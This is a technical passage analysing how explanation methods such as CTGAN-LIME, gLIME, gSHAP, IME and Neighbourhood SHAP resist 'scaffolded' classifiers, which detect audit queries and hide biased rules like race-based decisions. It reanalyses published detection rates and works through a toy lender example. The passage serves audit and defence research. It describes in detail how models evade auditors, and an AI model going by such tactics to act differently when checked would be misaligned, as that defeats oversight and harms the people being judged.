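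Either way, the sensitive feature varies by an accident of training or coding. A generator that followed its instructions exactly would make this explainer useless for the features it is supposed to check. Anyone running the explainer should count how often the sensitive feature changes among the queries before trusting a coefficient near zero.

### What CTGAN-LIME detected

Saito and colleagues tested an uninformed attacker and an informed one. The informed attacker had full access to the CTGAN generator and trained its detector on the generator's output. The table gives top-k detection rates in per cent.

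| Attacker | Explainer | COMPAS, top 1 / 3 / 5 | German Credit, top 1 / 3 / 5 | Communities and Crime, top 1 / 10 / 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | LIME | 0 / 42.7 / 70.9 | 0 / 47.2 / 65.6 | 0 / 9.2 / 35.5 |
| Uninformed | CTGAN-LIME, no pruning | 99.7 / 99.6 / 99.7 | 61.2 / 59.2 / 61.6 | 2.2 / 31.3 / 48.5 |
| Uninformed | CTGAN-LIME, pruning | 99.9 / 100 / 100 | 60.8 / 65.6 / 67.6 | 7.0 / 84.0 / 96.0 |
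| Informed | LIME | 0 / 38.4 / 69.1 | 0 / 44.8 / 64.8 | 0 / 8.8 / 36.1 |
| Informed | CTGAN-LIME, no pruning | 82.7 / 88.1 / 88.7 | 16.8 / 52.4 / 56.8 | 0.6 / 10.8 / 25.5 |
| Informed | CTGAN-LIME, pruning | 84.3 / 96.6 / 96.8 | 28.8 / 58.8 / 65.0 | 6.2 / 83.2 / 94.6 |

The defence clearly works on COMPAS. With pruning, race ranks first in 99.94% of explanations against the uninformed attacker and in 84.33% against the informed one, where standard LIME never ranks it first. On German Credit, the share of explanations that rank the sensitive feature first falls from 60.8% to 28.8% once the attacker has the generator. An auditor who explains a few dozen decisions would still notice it. The defence loses its advantage when the measure is whether the feature appears in the top five, which happens in 64.8% of explanations with standard LIME and 65.0% with the defended version.

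Against the informed attacker, CTGAN-LIME without pruning is less accurate than LIME on German Credit at top 5 (56.8% against 64.8%) and on Communities and Crime at top 30 (25.5% against 36.1%). These results are exceptions to Saito and colleagues' claim that CTGAN-LIME remains more accurate than LIME against this attacker.

Differences of one or two percentage points mean little here. On German Credit, the top-3 rate (59.2%) is lower than the top-1 rate (61.2%), which would be impossible if both came from the same ranking, so the explainer presumably ran again for each $k$. The percentages are also consistent with test sets of about a quarter of each table. For German Credit, that would be 250 rows, giving a standard error of about three percentage points.

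Pruning seems to help most on Communities and Crime, where the informed attacker lowers the top-10 figure only from 84.0% to 83.2% with pruning, but from 31.3% to 10.8% without it. This comparison may overstate the benefit of pruning, because the paper gives the informed attacker the generator but mentions neither the discriminator nor training on pruned rows. If the attacker's detector was trained only on unpruned queries, the attacker was not fully informed about the pruned version.

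### What top-10 and top-30 rates hide

On Communities and Crime, the explainer ranked the share of white residents among the top 10 features in 84% of communities. It ranked that feature first in only 7% (about 35 of 499), even though no other feature drove the biased rule.

Such a ranking is hard to act on because race might well appear in it even if the model doesn't use race. The table has many social and economic columns that are correlated with race, and when queries preserve these correlations, a linear fit can shift some weight from one column to another. To interpret the eighth-place ranking, an auditor would have to know how often the share of white residents ranks in the top ten for a model that doesn't use it, but Saito and colleagues don't report that false-alarm rate.

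The top-30 rate is even less informative. If the features behind the decoy were ranked at random, the sensitive feature would still reach the top 30 in 29 of 99 cases, or 29%. Standard LIME's 35.5% is close to that, but the pruned version's 96% is far above it, so the sensitive feature does have weight in the fit, though not enough to stand out.

### Did the explanations get worse?

Saito and colleagues used precision to check whether the defence spoils ordinary explanations. Precision is how often the model gives the same prediction for the explained row and for rows that match it on the features listed as important in the explanation.

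| | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 71.5% | 74.6% | 82.9% |
| CTGAN-LIME | 73.3% | 77.9% | 80.6% |

The scores are close, with CTGAN-LIME ahead on two tables and behind on the third. But precision depends on how lopsided the predictions are and on where the matching rows come from, which the paper doesn't specify. A model that called nearly every German applicant a good customer would give the same prediction for most rows, whatever the explanation picked out. So the scores rule out a large loss of quality by this measure but show little else.

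### Three other generators

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried three generators, which they fitted into LIME, SHAP and a third explainer called IME.

- The *variational autoencoder* compresses a row into a short code and reconstructs the row from it. During reconstruction it randomly switches off parts of the network, a technique called dropout, so each attempt comes out slightly different. The results stay near the original row.
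- The *RBF network* represents the data as a collection of bell-shaped clusters and samples from those. It cannot sample near a given row.
- The *tree ensemble* picks a random decision tree and follows a path from root to leaf, setting column values on the way. It draws the remaining columns independently from the training rows in that leaf. It can generate rows from the whole table or fill in the missing values of a particular row.

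gLIME replaces LIME's queries with the generated rows. Of the three generators, only the autoencoder produces rows near the explained row, while the other two rely on LIME's proximity weights for locality. In gSHAP, the generator supplies the reference rows, and SHAP's splicing is unchanged.

In the earlier house example, gSHAP can avoid pairing a large house with a small one's price, but only if its generator produces reference rows close enough to the large house. Most of those rows then describe other large houses with high prices, so a price taken from one of them usually fits. gSHAP's RBF version, and its tree version when it samples from the whole table, don't have this advantage, but their reference rows are more plausible than the averages that k-means produces.

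IME computes Shapley values by sampling, without regression or cluster centres. To estimate the contribution of feature $i$, it draws a random order of the features and a random training row $w$. It then builds two queries, both of which take the features before $i$ in that order from the explained row and the features after $i$ from $w$. One query takes $i$ itself from the explained row and the other takes it from $w$. The attribution is the average difference between the model's outputs on the two queries.

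### Detection with matched attackers

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja gave the attackers the same generators as the explainers. The table shows top-1 detection rates, in per cent, for scaffolded models with one decoy. The deception rate is 100 minus the detection rate. Where there are two figures, the first is for an attacker trained on the standard explainer's queries, and the second is for an attacker trained with the generator that the explainer uses. The standard explainers have one figure because the two attackers are the same for them.

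| Explainer | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gLIME, autoencoder | 67.6 / 49.2 | 0 / 0 | 5.0 / 26.0 |
| gLIME, RBF network | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| gLIME, tree ensemble | 100 / 100 | 100 / 92.0 | 0 / 0 |
| SHAP | 42.6 | 9.9 | 18.0 |
| gSHAP, autoencoder | 44.7 / 20.7 | 18.8 / 25.0 | 11.5 / 15.5 |
| gSHAP, RBF network | 84.1 / 10.4 | 17.0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
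| gSHAP, tree ensemble, whole table | 92.9 / 20.2 | 28.0 / 0 | 23.5 / 0 |
| gSHAP, tree ensemble, near the row | 79.8 / 22.7 | 29.7 / 0 | 64.5 / 2.5 |
| IME | 77.0 | 67.0 | 7.5 |
| gIME, autoencoder | 51.1 / 46.3 | 25.0 / 28.0 | 28.0 / 17.0 |
| gIME, tree ensemble | 77.2 / 75.4 | 60.0 / 64.4 | 0 / 0 |

(For gSHAP with the tree ensemble near the row, the attacker trained on the whole-table variant, so it was not quite fully informed.)

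Tree-ensemble gLIME has the best result in the table. It withstands an informed attacker, one who has the same generator, on COMPAS and German Credit, where standard LIME detects nothing. RBF gLIME does just as well against an uninformed attacker but drops from 100% to 0% on both datasets against an informed one, so testing only against an uninformed attacker would not distinguish the two methods.

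An informed attacker undoes gSHAP's improvement. An auditor doesn't know which generator the owner prepared for, so a fair comparison takes the worst result over the four attackers that Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja built (one trained on standard queries and one for each generator). In the worst case, whole-table tree-ensemble gSHAP detects 20.2% on COMPAS and nothing on the other two tables, while standard SHAP detects 25.2% on COMPAS and 0% and 18.0% on the others. As the paper also suggests, this is probably because gSHAP still splices rows, and a spliced row can be implausible even if the generated row is plausible.

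Without an added generator, IME detected the bias in 77% of COMPAS cases and 67% of German Credit cases. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja call it the most robust of the three and recommend it for sensitive uses. That is fair for those two tables, but on Communities and Crime IME detected the bias in 7.5% of cases with one decoy, which is worse than SHAP, and in 56.5% with two.

Part of IME's strength may come from how it orders the features. With seven features, feature $i$ comes first in one order out of seven, and then one of the two queries is an unaltered training row. It comes last equally often, and then the other query is the explained row itself. So one query in seven is a real row, while KernelSHAP has no such queries among its partial coalitions. With 100 features the share drops to one in a hundred, which would fit the poor result on the widest table.

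Every generator performs poorly on the Communities and Crime dataset. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja attribute this to its population shares, which must add up to 1. The generators probably don't capture such a strict rule, while a detector can learn to spot rows that break it. The tree ensemble, for example, draws the leftover columns in a leaf independently, so the shares it generates need not add up to 1.

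For the versions of gLIME that use the RBF network and the tree ensemble, the paper reports 40 rates across all attackers, tables and numbers of decoys, and 37 of them are exactly 0 or 100%. Like standard LIME, these two versions fit nearly the same linear function for every row. A rate of 100% on 617 defendants is therefore closer to one success than to 617 independent successes, and a slightly different detector could change it to 0%.

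### What the attacker gives up

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja varied the certainty threshold that the COMPAS detector had to reach before the model used the biased rule, and recorded how often the model still used that rule on real defendants. Each explainer in the table was tested against an informed attacker with one decoy. The first figure is the share of real defendants who get the biased rule, and the second is the top-1 detection rate, both in per cent.

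| Required certainty | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gLIME, tree ensemble | 85.3 / 100 | 74.9 / 100 | 53.9 / 74.6 | 27.7 / 0 | 14.4 / 0 |
| gSHAP, tree ensemble, whole table | 62.3 / 70.6 | 51.3 / 42.6 | 43.0 / 20.9 | 35.8 / 8.1 | 30.6 / 4.2 |
| IME | 88.7 / 98.2 | 81.6 / 92.2 | 72.3 / 76.7 | 63.3 / 51.8 | 52.3 / 24.6 |
| gIME, tree ensemble | 93.2 / 95.3 | 87.1 / 90.5 | 81.7 / 82.5 | 72.5 / 67.6 | 60.8 / 53.4 |

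The performance of tree-ensemble gLIME drops sharply between settings of 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.5 it scored 74.6% in this experiment and 100% in the main one, which suggests that the result is unstable in this range. At 0.6 the model applies the racist rule to more than a quarter of defendants, but gLIME never ranks race first. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the improved explainers remain robust enough against cautious attackers, although that conclusion is mainly about gSHAP and gIME.

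Better sampling still limits how many defendants an attacker can subject to the biased rule, as the total variation bound predicts, though it doesn't prevent deception. Against standard LIME, an attacker at the usual setting of 0.5 could use the rule on 98.2% of defendants and escape detection completely. To escape tree-ensemble gLIME, the attacker has to use it on fewer than 30%.

gSHAP looks better by the same measure. An informed attacker at 0.5 used the biased rule on 43.0% of defendants, compared with 79.8% for the attack on standard SHAP. Whether this is a good trade depends on the regulator's priorities, because a lender that discriminates half as often does half the damage but may be harder to catch by other means.

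gIME holds up best. At 0.7 it still detects race in 53.4% of cases, while IME is down to 24.6%. Few owners could rely on that level of secrecy if the auditor examines more than a couple of decisions.

### Explanations of honest models

A defence is less useful if it also changes the explanations of honest models. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja trained four ordinary classifiers and measured the average absolute difference per feature between the original explanation and the one made with a generator. On COMPAS, with the tree ensemble as the generator, the differences were 0.077 to 0.116 between gLIME's and LIME's coefficients, 0.013 to 0.029 for the whole-table variant of gSHAP, and 0.007 to 0.023 for gIME. They call the gLIME differences considerable and the other two negligible. On their other two datasets, the gLIME differences were mostly smaller.

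They attribute the LIME gap to the instability of local linear fits. Another reason is that the two versions estimate different things. A linear fit to a function with curvature or interactions depends on where the sample lies, and correlated columns redistribute the weights. In the toy lender example, the decoy's coefficient fell from 0.5 to 0.1 without any change in the model. Neither version is the correct one in general. An auditor who switches to gLIME shouldn't compare its coefficients with LIME results from an earlier audit.

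In preliminary tests, gIME needed roughly 30–50% fewer samples than IME, but its error was slightly higher. The tree ensemble was slow because it was written in pure R.

### Realism, diversity and locality

Most of these trade-offs involve three requirements that *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) sets out for LIME samplers. Queries should look real, be diverse enough to show where the model's output changes, and lie near the explained row. *POMELO* concerns images, but the toy lender shows the same conflict. The table gives the coefficients of $G$, $D$ and $U$ in a linear fit without proximity weights, with a slight ridge penalty to settle any ties.

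| Queries | Openly biased model | Scaffolded model |
|---|---|---|
| Each column drawn independently | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Drawn from the true population | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 |
| Only rows with $G=D$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Only rows with $G=D=1$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the third row, the sampler keeps only the most typical applications, as it would with too strict a pruning threshold. The coin disappears from the explanation, but the sampler also removes every case that separates group from district, so the explanation no longer exposes even the undisguised model. In the last row, the queries are as realistic as before and closer to the explained application $(1,1,1)$, but every output is a refusal, so there is nothing to explain. A sampler can therefore be too realistic. It has to keep the rare combinations in which the sensitive feature and its proxies disagree.

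A GAN can also drop a rare category, because its absence barely changes the overall distribution and is hard for the discriminator to detect. Such imbalance is common: Xu and colleagues found that 636 of the 1,048 categorical columns in their datasets had one category in more than 90% of rows. If a protected group makes up 2% of applicants, a generator that never produces its members is off by only 0.02 in total variation, but an audit that relies on it cannot detect discrimination against them. CTGAN counters this during training by choosing categories in proportion to the logarithm of their frequency, so rare ones appear more often than they would at their natural frequency. CTGAN-LIME works against this remedy by replacing the random conditions with the explained row's own categories. Saito explains in *Making explainability algorithms more robust with GANs* that the random conditions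 make the output more diverse, and that CTGAN-LIME replaces them to gain locality.

A sampler can also ignore locality and leave it to the proximity weights, as gLIME does with two of its generators. That has a cost too. *GLIME*, whose method is unrelated to gLIME despite the name, traces much of LIME's instability to samples with very small weights. When most queries count for almost nothing, the regularisation penalty dominates the fit. A narrow kernel over a global sample therefore wastes queries, and a wide one gives an explanation that is hardly local. (Neighbourhood SHAP, from Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, weights SHAP's reference rows by distance instead.)

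Ademi and colleagues measured all three properties on photographs of celebrities, using a classifier for hair colour. They compared LIME's usual methods, such as blacking out parts of a picture, with two newer generators. A normalising flow maps each picture to a code that can be altered and mapped back, and a diffusion model adds noise and then removes it with small deviations. On a score that rises as pictures become less typical, unaltered photographs averaged 413, the flow's queries 398 and the diffusion model's 415. Blacked-out pictures scored 717, higher than the 640 for unrelated pictures of animals and vehicles. The diffusion model's queries were also the most diverse.

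A third sampler repainted only selected regions. Its samples looked about as realistic as the others but were less diverse, because it rarely changed all the hair at once. Good settings were hard to find, and the authors chose them by inspecting samples. Producing 1,000 queries took about two seconds with the usual methods, five with the flow and 35 with the diffusion model.

Two of their observations also apply to audits of tables. First, they note that if every blond celebrity had blue eyes, a realistic sampler would change hair and eyes together, and the explanation would highlight both. The tie between group and district has the same effect in a table. Second, they found that explanations score best on a standard quality test when the test alters pictures the same way the explainer did, so there is reason to be wary of precision figures like those for CTGAN-LIME whenever the source of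 the test rows is unclear.

Other recent work on samplers also aims to improve explanation quality rather than to prevent deception. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) sort the problems that LIME variants address into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency, with no separate category for deliberate deception. *ABLE* (2025) names stability and fidelity as the two critical properties of a local explanation and lists several samplers meant to improve such explanations. The deception results above come from generators published between 2016 and 2019. Flows and diffusion models for tables seem to be untested against scaffolded models.

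## Weighting SHAP's reference rows by distance

Neighbourhood SHAP gives more weight to reference rows that resemble the explained row. Its reference rows are real, whereas gSHAP generates new ones. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues designed it mainly to make SHAP more local, and they present resistance to scaffolded models as a further benefit.

The motivating example for Neighbourhood SHAP is a model with two numeric features. It returns $2x_2^2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise, so with $x_2=2$ the output is 8 for positive $x_1$ and −4 otherwise. Standard SHAP and LIME give $x_1$ the same attribution however far it is from zero. Neighbourhood SHAP gives $x_1$ a smaller attribution the further it is from zero, because small changes in $x_1$ then no longer change the output.

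### The estimator

Standard SHAP counts all reference rows equally. For each coalition $S$, Neighbourhood SHAP instead weights each reference row $x^*$ by an exponential kernel over the unknown features $\bar S$:

$$d(x^*_{\bar S}\mid x_{\bar S})=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x_{\bar S},x^*_{\bar S})^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$D$ is a distance, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as $D$ grows. According to Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' supplement, the experiments use Euclidean distance for numeric columns and count a mismatch in a categorical column as a distance of 1. At a bandwidth of 0.5, a single categorical mismatch therefore reduces the weight to $e^{-4}\approx 0.018$. A spliced row copies its known features from the explained row, so $D$ is also the distance between those two rows.

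Multiplying the kernel by the ordinary reference distribution $r$ gives the *neighbourhood distribution*

$$n(x^*_{\bar S}\mid x)=n_c\cdot d(x^*_{\bar S}\mid x_{\bar S})\cdot r(x^*_{\bar S}\mid x)$$

where the constant $n_c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Values are likely under $n$ if they are both common in the data and close to those of the explained row.

Sampling from $n$ directly would require a model of it. Neighbourhood SHAP uses importance sampling instead, which draws from a distribution that is available and corrects the average with weights. With $L$ reference rows, the estimate is

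$$v_n(S,x)\approx\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} d(x^*_{i,\bar S}\mid x_{\bar S})\,f(x_S,x^*_{i,\bar S})}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} d(x^*_{i,\bar S}\mid x_{\bar S})}$$

This estimator is called self-normalised because its denominator estimates the unknown constant from the same sample. A ratio of two sample averages is generally slightly biased in a finite sample, but it converges to the right value as the sample grows. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues called the estimator unbiased in their preprint and corrected this to "consistent" in the published version.

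The formula is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard kernel regression method. To predict $y$ at a point $z^*$, it averages the known values $y_i$, giving more weight to those whose $z_i$ lie close to $z^*$. Here $z_i$ is the values that reference row $i$ supplies, $y_i$ is the model's output on the resulting splice, and $z^*$ is the explained row's own values for the same features. So $v_n$ estimates the actual prediction $f(x)$ from the outputs on nearby splices.

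With an infinite bandwidth, every weight is 1, so the method is ordinary KernelSHAP. As the bandwidth approaches zero, the guess approaches $f(x)$ for every coalition. Revealing a feature then changes nothing, so all attributions go to zero.

An auditor can change the bandwidth $\sigma$ without making new queries, because $\sigma$ affects only the weights, not the outputs $f(x_S,x^*_{i,\bar S})$. For a seven-column table with ten reference rows, the auditor can store the 1,260 outputs and recompute the explanation for any bandwidth. When a GAN or Gaussian noise generates the neighbourhood, each new bandwidth requires new queries.

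But this also means the owner receives the same queries as in a standard SHAP audit, including all the distant, implausible splices. The model can still recognise those and answer them deceptively, so the defence relies on giving those answers very little weight.

(The same paper also proposes Smoothed SHAP, which averages the finished SHAP values of neighbouring rows. It gives distant splices their full weight in each of those values, so there is no reason to expect it to resist a scaffolded model.)

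### Why splices with neighbours are more plausible

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate the effect with data that lie on a ring. If the ring has radius 1 and the explained point is $(0.6, 0.8)$, combining its first coordinate with the second coordinate of the reference point $(-1, 0)$ gives the splice $(0.6, 0)$. The splice lies well inside the ring, at a radius of 0.6, although both source points are on the ring. A nearby reference point such as $(0.65, 0.76)$ gives the splice $(0.6, 0.76)$, at a radius of 0.97. In their plot with a bandwidth of 0.1, the splices used by Neighbourhood SHAP stay close to the explained point, while KernelSHAP's leave the ring.

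Narrowing LIME's kernel did not help in Slack and colleagues' tests, but SHAP has an advantage. When SHAP replaces some of the explained row's features with those of a close neighbour, the resulting row is also close to the explained row, whichever features are replaced.

The paper's argument requires the data to be "to some extent coherent", and it can fail when columns must obey a strict rule. Suppose two population shares must add up to 1. The explained community has 0.60 and 0.40, and its neighbour has 0.61 and 0.39. The splice $(0.60, 0.39)$ is very close to both, but its shares add up to 0.99, so a detector that checks the sum recognises it as a splice. Communities and Crime has many such columns, and the paper does not test the method on that table.

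### A binary sensitive feature almost disappears

For the toy lender's openly biased model and the application $(1,1,1)$, standard SHAP attributes 0.5 to group membership $G$ and 0 to both the district $D$ and the coin $U$. Neighbourhood SHAP with a bandwidth of 0.5 changes the expected outputs as follows.

| Known features | $v$, standard SHAP | $v_n$, bandwidth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| none, or $U$ | 0.5 | 0.9976 |
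| $D$, or $D$ and $U$ | 0.5 | 0.9820 |
| any set that includes $G$ | 1 | 1 |

When only $D$ is known, half the reference rows supply $G=1$ with a weight of 1, ignoring the coin, which cancels out. The other half supply $G=0$ with a weight of 0.018, so the weighted average is $0.5/(0.5+0.5\times0.018)=0.982$. When nothing is known, the rows with $G=D=0$ differ in two places and have a weight of only $e^{-8}\approx0.0003$, which brings the average even closer to 1.

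In a random ordering, $G$ comes before $D$ half the time and after it half the time, so

$$\phi_G=\tfrac12(1-0.9976)+\tfrac12(1-0.9820)\approx0.010$$

$$\phi_D=\tfrac12(0.9820-0.9976)\approx-0.008$$

The attribution to group membership has dropped to about a fiftieth of its former value. The district, which the model doesn't use, now has an attribution nearly as large, with the opposite sign. $U$ still gets 0.

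This happens because only a row with a different value of $G$ can reveal $G$'s effect. For a numeric feature such as income, some reference rows differ only slightly from the explained row, and a slight difference can change the decision for an applicant near the model's threshold. A binary feature such as $G$ has no nearby alternative value, so every row that could reveal the lender's discrimination is at a distance of at least 1, and the kernel gives it little weight.

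Distance is also a poor substitute for plausibility in this table. A typical person outside the group has $G=0$ and $D=0$, two mismatches away from the explained applicant, while the less common combination $G=0$, $D=1$ is only one mismatch away. Only 10% of the reference rows with $G=0$ have $D=1$, but they receive 86% of the kernel's weight on $G=0$ rows when nothing is known. The kernel therefore favours the combination that the toy lender's detector treats as a sign of a query.

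### How rescaling hides the loss

Neighbourhood SHAP's attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction in the neighbourhood, so their scale differs from that of standard SHAP's. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the attributions by the sum of their absolute values, or by their standard deviation, before comparing the two methods.

In the toy example, the absolute values sum to 0.018. Dividing by this sum gives $G$ 57% of the attribution and $D$ −43%. An auditor who sees only these percentages would still rank group membership first, with the district close behind, and would not know that the unscaled attribution for $G$ is only 0.010. This result would count as a success in a top-1 detection rate.

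Rescaling can hide the loss even more completely. The KernelSHAP formula in Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' supplement weights each reference row by its distance over *all* features, regardless of which are unknown. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that the SHAP values for a set of reference rows are the average of the values computed against each row separately. With one fixed weight per row, Neighbourhood SHAP becomes a weighted version of that average. In the toy example, this gives $D$ exactly 0, as it should, but $G$ only 0.0024. After rescaling, $G$ has 100% of the attribution, as in standard SHAP, although its unscaled value is about 200 times smaller.

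Printing the total that the attributions divide up would expose the problem. For the toy lender, this total is 0.0024 with either version of the weights and 0.5 with standard SHAP.

Rescaling also makes it easier to compare explanations of the scaffolded model, which returns $G$ when $G$ and $D$ agree and $U$ otherwise. Using the first version of the weights and a bandwidth of 0.5, the shares for two applications are:

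| Application | Standard SHAP: $G$, $D$, $U$ | Neighbourhood SHAP: $G$, $D$, $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,1)$ | 40%, 40%, 20% | 34%, 34%, 32% |
| $(1,1,0)$ | 43%, 43%, −14% | 49%, 49%, −3% |

The defence strengthens the decoy in the first case and weakens it in the second. At $(1,1,1)$ the scaffolded rule takes a majority vote of three ones, so changing any single feature does not change the refusal. The nearest rows therefore don't show which feature matters, and the rows that change two features barely distinguish the coin from the other features.

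### In what sense the Shapley axioms still hold

Carmichael and Scheirer consider it unclear whether Neighbourhood SHAP keeps SHAP's properties. According to the supplement, replacing $v$ with $v_n$ preserves the Shapley axioms because they apply to any value function. This is correct, but preserving the axioms guarantees less than an auditor might assume.

The dummy axiom requires an attribution of zero for a feature that never changes the *value function*. A feature can change the value function even if the *model* doesn't use it, as $D$ changes $v_n$ in the toy lender's case. While $D$ is unknown, a reference row with $G=D=0$ has two mismatches. Once $D$ is known, the distance no longer includes it, so the same row has one mismatch and its weight rises. Many more of the weighted splices then have $G=0$, and the expected output falls.

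Ghalebikesabi and colleagues object that conditional Shapley values give non-zero attributions to unrelated features. They say Neighbourhood SHAP keeps the properties of marginal Shapley values if the bandwidth is small enough. In the toy example, the attribution to $D$ approaches zero as the bandwidth shrinks, but the attribution to $G$ shrinks just as fast. Their ratio tends to −0.8, so after rescaling $D$ keeps a share of −44%.

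The efficiency axiom still holds, but the attributions now add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and the neighbourhood average. Standard SHAP explains why the lender refused this applicant when it accepts half of all applicants, whereas Neighbourhood SHAP explains why it refused this applicant when it also refused nearly everyone similar, which leaves little to explain. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out more generally that different reference distributions define different value functions, and so different target Shapley values. A small attribution at a narrow bandwidth therefore doesn't show whether the lender treats the two groups differently, even though it isn't an estimation error.

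### Two tests against an attacker

The first robustness experiment measures how well detectors can tell splices from real rows at different bandwidths. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained two kinds of detector that combine many decision trees, a random forest and LightGBM. They used four tables: Adult (census records for predicting income), bike rentals, Boston house prices and iris flower measurements. For each table, they made splices by drawing as many coalitions as there were rows and filling the unknown features from reference rows. They repeated this ten times.

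They scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random real row a higher "real" score than a random splice. Guessing gives 0.5. The detectors did significantly worse when the reference rows came from a narrower neighbourhood, and could not tell splices from real rows at small bandwidths.

These detectors trained on local splices, so the experiment comes close to testing an informed attacker. But the method itself causes part of the fall in AUC. As the bandwidth approaches zero, every splice approaches a copy of the explained row, which is real, and no detector can distinguish an exact copy from real data. The attributions also shrink to zero. The method needs a bandwidth that weakens the detector but leaves enough contrast to show the bias, and AUC alone isn't enough to determine whether one exists.

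A low AUC is also informative only if the detectors are good. The paper explicitly assumes that they can identify where the real data lie, but a better detector might still succeed where these two failed.

The second experiment runs an actual deception on COMPAS, following the set-up of Slack and colleagues, with race as the sensitive feature and one unrelated column as the decoy. It compares KernelSHAP with Neighbourhood SHAP at a bandwidth of 0.5, dividing each explainer's absolute attributions by their sum. According to the text, for ten randomly chosen individuals, the unrelated column had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, and race had a higher relative attribution than with KernelSHAP.

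The plot's caption makes a weaker claim, that the attack affects Neighbourhood SHAP *less*, and describes the results as an average over ten runs rather than ten individuals. It also says that without the attack, both explainers attribute the predictions only to race. With weights based on the unknown features, any column correlated with race would also receive some attribution, as $D$ does in the toy example, so the experiment may have used the supplement's whole-row weights instead.

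Ten individuals are enough to show the direction of a large effect, but not to establish a detection rate. Even if the defence had worked on all ten, its true failure rate could be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). The test covers only one table, one bandwidth and one decoy. The description also doesn't mention an attacker who trained a detector specifically on nearby splices of COMPAS rows.

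The rescaling is another reason for caution, because race is binary in this table. If the experiment treated it as categorical, a defendant of another race had at most $e^{-4}$ times the weight of an otherwise identical defendant of the same race. The unscaled attribution to race was then probably around 0.02 or less, for a model whose output runs from 0 to 1. The comparison can show that race received most of the remaining attribution, but not how much attribution remained.

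Later papers mostly accept the result without testing it. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, lists the method as a defence against the attack of Slack and colleagues. Carmichael and Scheirer also say it mitigates that attack, but they find it unclear how the quality of its explanations compares with that of standard SHAP. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) chooses reference rows that resemble the anomaly being explained, but to make explanations more relevant, not to resist deception. No one seems to have independently replicated the COMPAS test. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) sets a stricter standard, under which changing a model's behaviour away from the real data must not change its Shapley values much.

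The supplement includes one comparison of explanation quality. For each row, the test replaces the 20% of features that the explanation ranks highest with average values, retrains the model and measures the change in performance. A larger change suggests that the explanation picked out more important features. Neighbourhood SHAP produced a larger change than standard SHAP on Adult, bike rentals and Boston, with both global and local averages. On Adult, accuracy changed by 0.364 with local averages, compared with 0.276 for standard SHAP. These results are mildly encouraging for ordinary use, but the comparison doesn't test whether an explanation shows discrimination.

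### Choosing a bandwidth

The toy lender's openly biased model shows how much this choice matters. The table uses weights based on the unknown features and the application $(1,1,1)$.

| Bandwidth | $G$ | $D$ | $G$ and $D$ after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00000006 | −0.00000005 | 56%, −44% |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | −0.008 | 57%, −43% |
| 0.83 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 69%, −31% |
| 1 | 0.21 | −0.06 | 77%, −23% |
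| 2 | 0.41 | −0.02 | 94%, −6% |
| infinite | 0.50 | 0 | 100%, 0% |

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest choosing $\sigma$ adaptively, so that the 25% of reference rows closest to the explained row receive no more than 75% of the total weight. In the toy example, a bandwidth of 0.5 gives the closest quarter 98%, which exceeds this limit. The smallest bandwidth that meets the limit is 0.83, which raises the attribution to $G$ from 0.010 to 0.13. This is an improvement, but 0.13 is still only about a quarter of the original value.

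They also recommend plotting the attributions for normalised features over bandwidths from 0 to three times the number of columns, which is 0 to 9 for the toy lender. The plot needs no extra queries and is more informative for an audit than any single bandwidth. It should also show unscaled values, because a biased model with a binary feature gives a sensitive feature an attribution that is near zero at narrow bandwidths and rises steadily as the bandwidth increases.

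With numeric features, a change along the curve can itself be informative. In one of the paper's examples, an hour in the bike-rental data has a normalised temperature of 0.82, compared with a median of 0.50. Standard SHAP gives temperature a positive attribution and Neighbourhood SHAP gives it a negative one. This is probably because warmer weather generally increases rentals, but not when it is already hot. Temperature and rentals have a correlation of +0.47 overall, but −0.08 among hours within 0.05 of this hour's temperature.

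Narrow bandwidths are also unstable where data are sparse. The weights are relative, so if the two closest reference rows are at distances of 1 and 1.5, a bandwidth of 0.5 gives the first about 150 times the weight of the second. The explanation then depends almost entirely on one row, which may not be similar to the row being explained. In the bike-rental example, the standard error for the hour of the day fell from about 582 to 131 as the bandwidth grew, compared with 128 for standard SHAP. The plots for that table used 2,000 reference rows, whereas an auditor with the usual ten cluster centres would have few true neighbours to weight.

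Wide tables make the problem worse, because all rows are far apart. With 100 independent, normally distributed columns, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two random rows averages 200 and typically varies by about 28. At a bandwidth of 0.5, a difference of 28 changes the weight by a factor of $e^{113}$, so the closest row gets practically all the weight. At a bandwidth of 300, the top of the recommended range, all the weights are nearly equal and the method is back to standard SHAP. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues warn that Euclidean distance can mislead in high dimensions, and suggest a distance learned by a random forest. In their tests of how well explanations predict the model's output near a row, the bandwidth made more difference on tables with fewer features.

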